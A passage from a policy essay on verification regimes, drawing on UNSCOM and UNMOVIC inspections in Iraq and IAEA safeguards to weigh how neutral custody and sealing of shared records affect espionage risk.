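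Iraq's decision to admit UNMOVIC is weak evidence of the effect of the new rules. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraq let inspectors back in 2002, after refusing for years, mainly because of the American military build-up. Exposure of the spying was also not the only reason UNSCOM failed. Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, several months before the most damaging reports appeared. But Iraq had complained about spying earlier, and the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters to demand its return.

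The interruption did harm, whatever its cause. UNMOVIC found that after monitoring became fully operational, Iraq worked on banned missiles only from 1999 to 2002, when inspectors were absent. If a spying scandal drove inspectors out of data centres, State B might lose far more information about compliance than its intelligence services had gained from the spying.

A small study suggests that shared work can reduce suspicion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) describes two years of meetings between Russian and American experts. They largely agreed on how the IAEA judges states and uses information from governments, though the organisers had expected sharp differences. Where participants disagreed, Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often took the same side against former government officials. Some participants wanted a standard procedure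 for receiving information from states, so that other member states could see how the agency handles it. The experts had agreed to join the dialogue and spoke only for themselves, so their governments might be much harder to persuade.

The evidence on whether neutral custody reduces the risk of espionage is weak. Researchers can count only the operations that have been exposed, and nobody has compared similar records under national, bilateral and neutral custody. The known cases show that intelligence services have exploited neutral institutions, but not how often this happens. There is better evidence that sealing the records reduces the risk, because anyone can examine the mathematics and test the equipment.

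The two states could test the custodian's security before handing over any real records. They could fill its computers with invented telemetry and logs, then pay independent specialists to try to steal them by hacking, bribery or a forged court order. Each successful theft would reveal a weakness to repair. The states' own intelligence services would probably not reveal their best methods in such a test, so a custodian that passed could still be vulnerable to the attackers it most needed to stop.
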